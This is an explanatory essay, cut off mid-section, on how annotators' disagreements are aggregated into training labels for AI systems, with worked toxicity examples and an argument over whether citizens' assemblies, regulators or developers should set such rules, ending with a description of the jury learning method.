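# Setting label aggregation rules through public or participatory processes

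## How annotators' disagreements become one label, and who decides how

Data annotation is the work of labeling examples used to train or test an AI system. The annotators who do this work range from crowdworkers to specialists in a field. In a typical job, they read a comment from a social network and decide whether it is toxic. Developers often give the same comment to several annotators, because any one of them may misread it or answer carelessly. On a question like this, the answers often differ. A label aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the differing answers into the target a model trains on.

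Label aggregation rules help determine what counts as toxic, hateful or helpful in systems that many people use. The people who build these systems usually choose the rules. Some researchers now ask whether the public could choose them instead, through an assembly of randomly selected residents, an exercise in drafting principles for an AI system, or a regulator.

### Where the labels go

A classifier trained on labelled comments gives each new comment a score. The platform running it sets a decision threshold, the score at which the system acts, for instance by removing the comment.

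Training a chatbot takes more steps. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank several possible replies to a prompt. Second, where more than one annotator has ranked the same replies, the developers combine the rankings by majority or some other rule. Third, they use the resulting rankings to train a reward model, which can score any reply. Fourth, they adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, drops the reward model but still trains on human preferences, so developers who use it still have to handle disagreement.

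*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind this pipeline: that each person has a preference between two replies, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is error, and if all of it were, aggregation might well recover a true signal. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Some annotators also pick whatever label maximises their pay.

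Ambiguity also causes some of the disagreement. A short message without its context may support two readings, and vague instructions leave annotators to guess what the question means. A fine-grained answer scale also produces more variation than a plain yes or no. Such problems seem to cause most of the disagreement in data used to train chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most cases came from factors such as an underspecified task or differing preferences about the style of the reply.

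Annotators also disagree because their values and experience differ. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does, and that political and racial attitudes correlate with what people call toxic. Members of a community interpret gang-related language differently from academic annotators. These effects depend on the task. Demographic attributes do not consistently explain annotators' answers to less socially charged questions, such as whether two words have similar meanings.

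These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate speech dataset with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could reflect one person misreading the post. More annotators per item and information about their backgrounds would help. Without either, a rule that gives dissent more weight also amplifies mistakes, while one that discards dissent may lose the judgement of the people who understood the post best.

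### The rules on offer

Majority vote keeps the most common answer and discards the rest, treating all annotators as equally reliable. Some projects require more than a bare majority, and a few send ties to an extra annotator or an expert.

Reliability weighting drops the assumption that all annotators are equally accurate. The classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one true label that nobody observes. Each annotator has a table of error rates, which includes, for example, how often they answer "toxic" when the true label is "not toxic". The algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the error rates and how common each label is, searching for the values that make the observed answers most probable. The resulting label estimates give more weight to annotators whose answers appear more informative about the true label.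 Because the model allows only one true label per item, it treats every disagreement as an error by at least one annotator.

Group weighting corrects for differences between the annotator pool and the population. In the version that *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes, an annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If a group makes up 20% of the population and 10% of the pool, each of its annotators gets a weight of two. Matching the population is one possible aim. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which models how survey answers spread across groups, presents two alternatives alongside population weighting: equal weight for every group, and an inverse weighting that shifts influence towards smaller groups.

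All of these rules can produce either a hard label, which names a single answer such as "toxic", or a soft label, which records the share of annotators (or of weight) behind each answer. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat both as problems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, with annotators as voters and the label as the election result. They consider soft labels a more natural fit where the right answer is subjective. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, models trained on soft labels matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones.

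### Ten annotators and one comment

Suppose ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, judge whether a comment targeting group B is toxic. One annotator from group A and all three from group B say it is.

| Rule | Calculation | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 10 say "toxic" | "not toxic" |
| Equal weight per group | (1/7 + 3/3) ÷ 2 = 57% | "toxic" |
| Population weight, if group B is a tenth of the population | 0.9 × 1/7 + 0.1 × 3/3 = 23% | "not toxic" |
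| Inverse weight, same population | 0.1 × 1/7 + 0.9 × 3/3 = 91% | "toxic" |
| Soft label, one person one vote | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% toxic, 60% not toxic |

The annotators' answers are the same in every row. The hard label flips once group B carries more than five twelfths (about 42%) of the total weight. Population weighting can reduce a minority's influence, even though it sounds like a rule that protects minorities. Here it cuts group B's influence to a third, because the group makes up 30% of the pool but only 10% of the population.

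Reliability weighting has no row because the weights can't be computed from one comment; they depend on how each annotator labeled all the others. If group A outvotes group B on many comments like this one, the method will tend to discount a "toxic" label from group B as oversensitive.

The soft label records the share of annotators who objected but not which group they belonged to. It would also be 40% if the four objectors were spread evenly across both groups, which would be a different situation. The soft label also doesn't settle what happens to the comment. If a classifier learned to score it at exactly 40%, a platform that removes comments at a threshold of 30% would take it down, and one with a threshold of 50% would leave it up.

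The example simplifies reality in two ways. First, targeted groups do not always see more harm than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asians. A rule that gives the targeted group's ratings more weight will therefore remove some comments and restore others. Second, members of the same group do not always agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities view slurs they have reclaimed, argues that a simple split between insiders and outsiders hides real differences among the insiders.

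### Who sets the rule now

Dataset makers usually resolve annotators' disagreements by majority vote. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, calls this standard practice but gives no percentage. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those where the makers had to reduce several annotations to one label, 34% reported majority voting and 14% had a skilled annotator settle each item by hand. Two papers used the Dawid-Skene method. The largest share, 46%, reported the method unclearly or not at all. The sample leans towards popular datasets from top conferences, so practice elsewhere is probably no better documented.

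Munir and colleagues argue that majority vote mainly removes the perspectives of people who are outnumbered, and that the result typically defaults to a Western, White and male point of view. They add that the usual quality checks make this worse, because a project can raise its agreement score by dropping the annotators who dissent. Their review openly argues against majority vote, and the *ModelCitizens* figures are a reason to be cautious about assuming which way the majority errs. Still, it is hard to dispute that majority vote discards minority views. In the example above, a dataset that stores only "not toxic" has lost the four objections and the fact that all three annotators in group B objected. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) notes that many datasets include only the aggregated label, so later users often cannot recover this information.

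Munir and colleagues also describe how more and more projects have a model propose the label and ask a human to check it. People are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it, so some disagreement is never recorded, and even a fair aggregation rule can't take it into account.

Decisions about how to combine labels tend to be small and local. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset covering 15 African languages, had three or four annotators per item and used majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that four annotators sometimes split two against two, and in five of the languages the rule then gave "hate" priority over the other labels. This rule is defensible. It amounts to a judgement that missing hate speech is worse than flagging innocent speech, and the dataset's makers made that judgement for everyone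 who later uses the data.

Coyne describes three roles that annotators can play. In the first, extension, they stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. His example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022, whose team acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences". The team wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. In the second role, evidence, annotators' judgement may reveal something the designers do not know. Coyne sees this approach in the work of a team at Anthropic, which let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. In the third, authority, annotators count because they represent the population, like a small legislature.

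The choice between these roles affects which aggregation rule is suitable. If annotators merely extend the designers' views, disagreement is noise and a hard label will do. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, the spread of opinion is what designers are trying to measure, so a soft label is better. If they have authority, Coyne says, designers need a moral argument about fairness to justify the rule, and majority rule is a reasonable starting point, particularly when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. Group B, however, may lose every vote on comments about group B. In all three cases the designers still pick the rule, and Coyne finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. Bachmann and colleagues likewise say that a small number of decision-makers make consequential design choices across AI development.

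### Three public routes

Developers could hand the choice to a citizens' assembly, a collective constitution exercise or a regulator. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected residents, who learn about a question, deliberate and make a recommendation or decision. A collective constitution exercise asks members of the public to propose and vote on written principles for an AI system's behaviour. Anthropic ran one in 2023 called Collective Constitutional AI. A regulator can write a legally binding rule or approve one written by someone else. Bachmann and colleagues lean towards assemblies and regulators. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could settle how much weight different groups of stakeholders should get, and that regulators or civil society organisations with enough technical skill could represent the wider public.

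Whichever body does the work, it matters a great deal whether it makes the decision or is only consulted. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" classes consultation as a form of tokenism, below partnership and citizen control. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the ladder to AI and concludes that current practice rarely goes beyond informing or consulting people.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a finer scale, from level 0, where a company or agency decides alone, to level 5, where democratic bodies also control when and how the public decides. Suppose an assembly considers the ten annotators' labels and concludes that every group should carry equal weight, so that the comment counts as toxic. At level 1, the company interprets this recommendation as it likes. At level 2, the assembly must produce a rule precise enough to put into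 practice, and the company must adopt it unless it amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the company cannot veto a rule that is feasible and within the assembly's remit. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically whenever an agreed condition occurs, such as the release of a new model.

The best-known efforts by companies rank low on this measure. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI arguably at level 1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles, and Anthropic merged duplicates and reworded them slightly before training a research model. One clause later went into training a deployed model. Meta's Community Forums, which gather a representative public to discuss AI, are also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the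 public, and its broader policy opinions do not bind the company. Similarly, a regulator's rules may fully bind a company even if the citizens' responses to its consultation were not binding on anyone.

Coyne warns of developers who advertise that experts or the public decided how a system behaves, when those groups only gave advice and the developers kept most of the control. This does harm because it makes the advisers seem responsible for bad outputs they never had the power to prevent.

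One open question is whether assemblies, constitution exercises or regulators could set an aggregation rule, which would specify who counts as a juror, how much weight a minority's objection gets, and whether the target is one label or a spread of labels. No citizens' assembly is known to have done this for AI labels, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from assemblies that chose voting systems, companies' exercises in public input, and regulators' rules for combining several experts' readings. Studies of people using configurable systems are more directly relevant, but they involve no public body.

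The other question is whether lay people could understand such a rule well enough to govern it. Bachmann and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems and say that methods for eliciting non-experts' preferences on technically complex decisions still have to be developed. Explaining how ten people judged one comment takes a few minutes. It is much harder to predict how giving each group equal weight would affect the labels on a million comments, many of them aimed at no particular group, and experts may not be able to do it unaided either.

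## Whether these choices are technical or matters of value

Some of the choices that engineers make when they train a model look purely technical, such as which optimisation algorithm to use. If choosing a label aggregation rule is the same kind of decision, the case for involving citizens' assemblies or regulators looks weak before anyone asks whether lay people could cope with it. Bachmann and colleagues, who want the public to have a say in labelling and even in the choice of optimisation algorithm, adopt public oversight as a premise and leave the debate about it to other work. An explicit argument would need at least five premises:

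1. The aggregation rule changes what the trained system does.
2. Where annotators disagree, no fact settles which rule is right.
3. What the system does affects the public.
4. Value choices that affect the public in this way call for public authority.
5. The public can make such choices competently.

The argument requires the claim about competence, but that claim is about what lay people can do. Whether the choices are technical or matters of value, and who should make them, depends on the other four claims.

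### Which outputs the rule changes

Almost any rule gives the same label to a comment that every annotator calls toxic. The rule matters for comments that split the annotators, so its overall effect depends on how many of those a dataset contains. A single flipped label makes almost no difference to a model trained on thousands, but a change of rule flips labels in a pattern that the model can learn. Giving each group equal weight, for example, mostly flips labels on comments where one group objects and the other doesn't.

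*What Majority Labels Hide*, the study of sexism in Arabic comments, provides some direct evidence that the aggregation rule changes outputs and that a gain on comments annotators disagreed about can come with a loss on those they all labeled the same way.

### Disagreement that is plain error

Some disagreement between annotators is just error, and statisticians can choose a rule for handling it without public deliberation. For example, the question of whether a photo shows a pedestrian has a right answer, and developers can test which rule recovers it most often. Social choice theorists call voting to find a right answer epistemic voting. As Bachmann and colleagues explain, the best rule in such cases depends on what one assumes about the annotators' errors.

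Condorcet's jury theorem offers a mathematical defence of majority vote in such cases. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, and eleven do so about 99% of the time. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, three produce a correct majority 35% of the time and eleven only 25%, so hiring more annotators makes the labels worse. This could happen when most of the pool misreads a community's slang. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the theorem as a possible argument for democratic control of AI. It adds that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, although weaker versions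 exist.

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what is toxic for annotators to get right, and it is unclear whether there is one. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter to such a judgement and how much each should count. They also disagree about whether such questions have correct answers at all. Steingrüber and Baum argue that these two uncertainties leave a "justificatory gap", because developers can't defend the values they build into a system by proving them correct. Supporters of democratic control hope to fill the gap with a political justification, that the people who live with the system had a say in it. They can't easily add that the public is more likely to find the right answer, because that assumes there is a right answer, which they began by doubting.

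A toxicity dataset usually contains both slips and real differences of judgement. Specialists can remove some of the slips by asking annotators the same question twice or by screening out people who click at random. They still have to decide how readily to treat a lone objection as a slip, which means choosing between a greater risk of discarding real disagreement and a greater risk of keeping slips.

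### Weighing one error against another

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about choices like this, which involve inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

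A hard label is also a claim that someone accepts under uncertainty. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a comment is toxic. Let *M* be the harm of missing a toxic comment and *F* the harm of flagging an innocent one. The label "not toxic" has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and the label "toxic" has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. "Toxic" therefore has less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). This cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 20% if missing a toxic comment is four times as bad as flagging an innocent one.

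Majority vote on a yes-or-no question has a cutoff of 50%, so on this reading it treats the two errors as equally bad. AfriHate departed from that by letting "hate" win some ties. The comment that four of ten annotators called "toxic" would get that label if missing abuse counted as more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. This calculation treats the share of annotators who said "toxic" as the probability that the comment is toxic, which is crude even for factual questions, but it shows that a value judgement enters even when the label has a correct answer.

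Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes how experts aggregated labels by vote. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on the results when setting environmental limits for dioxin. Pathologists have evaluated the same liver slides from the female rats at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The 1990 evaluation, which the paper industry requested, used seven pathologists and a newer classification system. The pathologists still disagreed, so they voted, and their report called four votes out of seven a "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after this re-evaluation.

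Douglas does not show that the voting rule lowered the tumour count, and the newer categories may have caused much of the drop. But counting a slide as cancerous when three of the seven said it was could only have kept the count the same or raised it. A higher count would have made dioxin look more dangerous, which favours public health over the companies that pay for regulation. The four-out-of-seven rule therefore strikes a balance between those interests, even though it looks like a neutral way to settle a scientific disagreement.

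Douglas also argues that values matter little when the chance of error is tiny, or when an error would have no effect outside the research. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to consult the public about unanimous labels or about a dataset that no deployed system will use.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956), the classic reply to Rudner, proposes that scientists should assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for inoculating monkeys but not children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use people have in mind. Dataset makers likewise can't foresee everything that others will do with their labels, so Jeffrey's proposal resembles the case for publishing soft labels, such as "40% toxic", and letting each platform choose its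 own threshold.

Rudner anticipated this argument. A scientist who reports a probability, he argued, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. His answer has a more concrete version for labels. The figure of 40% holds only if each of the ten annotators counts equally, and it becomes 57% if each group counts equally. A soft label postpones the weighing of errors, but producing one still requires someone to decide how much each annotator's answer counts.

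Better mathematics may not settle the remaining choices. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that a recent critic has refuted some formulations of the inductive-risk argument, but maintain that inquiry still involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Social choice theory seems to support this. Theorists can prove which voting rules satisfy anonymity, the requirement that it makes no difference who cast which vote, but not that anonymity is desirable. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always desirable, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others.

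The second premise therefore needs amending. Facts sometimes determine the correct label, but they don't determine how to weigh the errors, or how much say each group should have when no correct answer exists. The amended premise doesn't by itself give the public any authority. Douglas assigns the weighing of errors to the scientists who make the choice, and developers could accept the whole argument from inductive risk and still make the decision themselves.

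### Why developers shouldn't simply decide

The ten annotators vote on a comment but have no say in how their votes are counted. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) argues against calling a majority vote like theirs democracy, even if annotators stand in for the public, because democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. Steingrüber and Baum class crowdsourced labels and RLHF as techniques for putting values into a system. Whoever decides what goes into the labels, whether experts or the affected public, decides those values.

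The premise that outputs affect the public is easy to accept for some systems. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) lists what automated decisions can influence: careers, education, money, welfare, healthcare and, where courts use pretrial risk scores, liberty. A toxicity classifier usually has milder effects, but it affects everyone who posts or reads on a platform. The premise is harder to accept for a classifier that sorts holiday photos, because it affects hardly anyone.

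Affecting people is too weak a test, though. A supermarket that stops selling meat affects its customers, but few people would want an assembly to choose its stock. Steingrüber and Baum use cases like this to work out when the values in an AI system need a public justification. They think the main worry is coercion. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order meat. If the user can easily buy it another way, such as through a rival product, the refusal is no worse than the supermarket's. The assistant's makers coerce the user only if there is no easy alternative, for instance because the assistant has become the standard way to shop.

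On this view, competition could achieve much of what supporters of public control want from an assembly, because people who dislike one product's labels could switch to another or adjust the settings. This is a good argument for filters that affect only what their own users see. But it doesn't help someone whose post a platform removes, because they have no say in which classifier the platform uses. The target of an abusive post can hide it from their own screen, but other people can still read it. Job applicants can't choose the software an employer uses to screen them.

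Switching products also helps only if the products differ. If majority vote is as standard as Munir and colleagues report, a dissatisfied user may find the same rule in the alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all embody the same values.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI governance altogether. He offers five objections:

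- Participation doesn't answer to any demand for legitimation.
- It overlaps with existing governance structures.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate the calls for it.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* replies to the first of these. It argues that many of the reasons for demanding legitimacy from a state also apply to companies that automate decisions, because private power shapes people's lives too. The paper holds that the right way to make power legitimate depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process is, and it doesn't conclude that companies must hold elections. For labels, this suggests that a rule behind a hiring tool needs more public backing than one behind a photo app.

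The objection about resources is hard to answer. Nobody will convene an assembly for each of the 591 dataset papers in the earlier survey, let alone for every dataset. A public body could at most set a general rule for a class of systems, such as moderation on large platforms, and developers would have to apply it to cases the body never saw. The charge of moral short-sightedness also has some merit. An assembly that hears a lot about abuse might give little thought to people whose dialect a classifier mislabels as abuse. And if members of a targeted group never joined the annotator pool, changing the aggregation rule won't add their answers.

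The overlap with existing structures is mainly an argument against assemblies. Himmelreich would rather make administrative and executive bodies more democratic, which is close to asking a regulator to set the rule, so his case leaves room for public authority. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) consider eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI to be misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

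Experts could also keep the decision by using "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule from moral philosophy that Steingrüber and Baum point to. An expert assigns a weight to each moral view, scores every option by each view's standards, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. A developer could apply the rule to the dispute over whether to give each person one vote or each group equal weight. But someone still has to choose the weights, and weights on moral views are harder to defend than weights on annotators. The use of this method would also need to be justified.

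The fourth premise therefore holds in a narrower form. A public body has a good claim to set a label rule if the rule affects people who can't avoid it and the stakes are high enough to justify a public process.

### Citizens choose aims and experts choose means

Even then, the public needn't decide everything. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano, 2015), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims, including "trade-off schedules" for cases where aims conflict, and that experts work out the means. He argues that citizens remain "in the driver's seat" if everyone else faithfully pursues those aims. He leaves the aims to citizens because modern societies have no publicly acceptable moral expertise. Individuals may recognise someone as wiser about values, but there is no shared standard for identifying such people, and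 officially giving them more power would signal that other people's interests matter less.

Christiano had states in mind rather than platforms, but his scheme fits the argument from inductive risk well. The question of how many false alarms are worth one missed piece of abuse belongs in a trade-off schedule. If citizens answer "four", experts can calculate a cutoff of 20%.

The line between aims and means is harder to draw for the rest of the rule, such as jury composition. Citizens might ask for a jury that represents everyone fairly, and experts could defend either population weighting or equal weight per group as meeting that request. In the ten-annotator example, the toxic share is 23% under population weighting and 57% under equal weight per group, so an expert who picks one as an implementation detail decides the label. To prevent this, citizens would have to choose the formula themselves,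 which is supposed to be the experts' job.

Minority weighting raises a different problem, because other settings can cancel its effect. Suppose citizens decide that each group should carry equal weight, and a classifier trained with those weights scores a comment at 57%. A platform that removes comments at 50% would take it down. If its engineers later raise the threshold to 60%, perhaps to reduce false alarms elsewhere, the comment stays up despite the citizens' decision. Citizens therefore need some authority over the threshold for their authority over the weights to matter much.

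The choice between a hard label and a soft one involves values, although it looks like the most technical of the three decisions because it concerns file formats and training methods. A dataset maker who stores only "not toxic" makes it impossible for anyone to weigh the errors differently later. Douglas observes that scientists take inductive risks at early stages that public decision-makers never see, such as when only the winning label is stored, so the public can't correct for them afterwards.

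Experts also influence the aims themselves. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, objects that people often decide differently depending on which of two equivalent descriptions of a problem they see. An assembly might accept a rule described as catching nine in ten abusive comments but reject the same rule described as missing one in ten. In Christiano's scheme, as Ivanković describes it, citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups have prepared. For label aggregation, developers or advisers would probably prepare the packages, and citizens could not choose a rule that the packages left out.

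Christiano has since added the condition that citizens must have reasonable grounds for confidence that experts are pursuing their aims, and must be able to respond when that confidence fails. Citizens don't need the experts' knowledge for this, as long as rival experts have the means and the motive to warn them. In data annotation, rival experts often lack the means because dataset makers withhold the individual labels or leave their method unclear. Any public control of the rule may therefore require publishing the individual labels, with suitable protection for the annotators' privacy.

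The division of labour between citizens and experts can still be useful, but it has to work as an exchange. Citizens state a trade-off, experts show them which comments would be labelled differently under several rules that fit it, and citizens then revise the trade-off. Steingrüber and Baum describe mixed procedures of this kind, in which the public proposes the relevant considerations and experts add missing ones or veto some.

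Bachmann and colleagues have a similar worry about experts. They think labelling is one of the points in AI development that call for collective control. Stakeholders who never annotate anything may still have views on which labels to use, where and how developers collect them, and which sources to trust. Bachmann and colleagues consider a labelled dataset legitimate only if the labelling process takes account of these views. They also expect the right weights for different groups to vary between stages of development. They want the weights to be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. This is a reasonable response to the shifting threshold, provided that the council's remit covers the threshold. However, they don't design or test such a council, and they accept that a democratic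 process doesn't guarantee good results.

### The council's own voting rule

A council that sets the weights also needs a rule for making that decision. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They argue that democratic procedures rest on assumptions about equality and inclusion that some of the people affected may reasonably reject, and that an unjustified procedure can't justify its results.

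The problem is a practical one for labels, because the council may have to vote using the same kind of rule it is debating. For example, an assembly of 90 people from group A and 10 from group B might vote on whether both groups should carry equal weight when annotators judge comments about group B. If all 10 members from group B and 36 from group A are in favour, the proposal fails by simple majority, with 46 votes out of 100. If the assembly instead gave each group equal weight in its own vote, support would average 70% (100% in group B and 40% in group A) and the proposal would pass, so in both cases the assembly would adopt the rule it voted with.

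Unanimity would avoid the problem but would probably settle very little. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Everyone may accept that moderation should protect people from abuse, but a developer couldn't work out from that how much weight to give three objections out of ten.

Christiano offers a better answer. He holds that an equal vote is valuable whatever the result, because people who disagree about the outcome can still see that the process treats them as equals. This supports giving each assembly member one vote, but it doesn't commit the assembly to counting each annotator's label equally, since members share power over a common decision while annotators supply judgements about comments. An assembly can therefore use majority rule to adopt a label rule that gives a minority extra weight, without contradicting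 itself.

It wouldn't necessarily do so, and in the example it doesn't. Christiano himself accepts that collective decision-making sometimes needs altering to avoid persistent minorities, groups that lose repeatedly. He also thinks a democratic decision loses authority if it violates people's equal basic rights. Those limits might protect group B from the worst outcomes, but they are too general to determine a weight.

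Developers face the same regress. A team that adopts majority vote for its labels has also used some rule to make that choice, often that whoever runs the project decides, and that rule is harder to defend to group B than an open vote. The regress is therefore no reason to leave the decision with developers, but it is a reason for an assembly to count its votes in more than one way and publish the results. If a label rule wins overall and also within each group, the choice of voting rule made no difference. If the result depends on how the votes are counted, as it does here, the vote has not resolved the disagreement between the groups, and a legislature or regulator with an independent mandate would have a better claim to settle it.

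## Choosing who sits on the jury

An assembly or regulator that sets a label rule has to say whose answers count, precisely enough for engineers to carry out the rule. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced one way to write such an instruction. Someone allots the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men, and a model predicts how jurors with those attributes would judge each comment. The number of seats can vary. Gordon and colleagues designed the method for developers and moderators, but a public body could allot the seats just as well.

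### How the method reaches a verdict

Jury learning needs a dataset that keeps each annotator's answers separate and records something about the annotators. Gordon and colleagues used one with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 annotators. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They also gave their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important to them. The method then takes four steps:

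1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate any comment. It works much like a film recommender, combining the text of the comment with the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to. Most annotators rated only 20 comments, so the model fills the gaps by borrowing from similar people.
2. Someone describes the jurors. A seat can specify one attribute or several. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from the university's AI institute, gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator wants a jury that is half women and includes eight parents.
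3. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries. The median of their averages is the verdict, and in the tests a value of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

Taking the median stops a few unusual juries or badly predicted jurors from deciding the result. The system also shows how much the juries agreed, so a moderator can tell a verdict that 85% of juries share from one that barely passed.

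The members of such a jury don't read the comment, because a model predicts how each of them would label it. The jury can therefore include people from groups that are missing from the comment's existing labels. Black annotators made up about 16% of the people in the test data. If a project randomly assigns five annotators to each comment from a pool like that, about 42% of comments will have no Black annotator. Jury learning can still seat Black jurors for those comments, whereas weighting can only adjust the labels already collected.

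The jury's composition can also change from one comment to the next, which Gordon and colleagues call a conditional jury. In one of their examples, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". A conditional jury therefore needs a second rule to decide which groups a comment concerns. Hashtags are a crude guide because many abusive comments have none, and Gordon and colleagues suggest topic modelling as an alternative. This second rule determines who gets the variable seats, so a public body that set the seats but left the topic detector to engineers would give up much of its control.

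### Seats as weights

Allotting jury seats to groups weights their votes. Suppose the ten annotators from the earlier example represent a large pool in which one in seven members of group A and every member of group B would call the comment toxic. If jurors vote yes or no instead of giving ratings, a 12-person jury with *b* seats for group B and the rest for group A will cast on average (12 − *b*) × 1/7 + *b* votes for "toxic".

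| Seats for group B | Average votes for "toxic" | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to its tenth of the population) | 2.6 of 12 | 21% | "not toxic" |
| 4 (closest to its share of the annotators) | 5.1 of 12 | 43% | "not toxic" |
| 5 | 6 of 12 | 50% | tie |
| 6 (equal weight per group) | 6.9 of 12 | 57% | "toxic" |

Five of the twelve seats give group B five twelfths of the weight, which was the tipping point in the original example. Verdicts would still vary between juries, because some draw no objector from group A and others draw two or three. With five seats for group B, about 26% of juries would have a majority for "toxic", 34% would have a majority against it, and 40% would tie. With six seats, about 60% would have a majority for "toxic" and the rest would tie.

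Each seat is a twelfth of the total, so seats can't be adjusted as finely as weights. Their effect is also linear, since every seat that moves from group A to group B adds the same six sevenths of a vote. Letting one group's united objection block a decision, however few seats the group holds, requires a different kind of formula from a fixed jury.

A counterfactual jury is the smallest change to the seats that would reverse a verdict. For a jury with eight seats for group A and four for group B, that might mean moving two seats from one group to the other. With more groups the search is harder, so Gordon and colleagues treat it as an optimisation problem. If *p* is the number of seats a group has now and *p\** the number it would have on the new jury, the program minimises the sum of (*p* − *p\**)² over all groups, provided that the seats still add up to twelve and the verdict flips. Squaring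 the changes is a design choice that favours trimming several groups a little, because taking two seats from one group adds four to the sum, while taking one seat from each of two groups adds two.

This could help an assembly decide which comments to examine. Members ought to look closely at any comment whose verdict flips when one jury seat is reassigned, because the jury's composition matters there. They can skip comments whose verdict stays the same under every arrangement of seats.

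### What moderators did with twelve seats

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, nearly all from Discord and some also active on Reddit or Twitch. Each moderator read a sample of comments from a fictional platform and used a simplified form to allot jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Two moderators chose "Other" to mean "anyone", but in the system it meant people who describe themselves as "Other", so the researchers left their juries out of the analysis.

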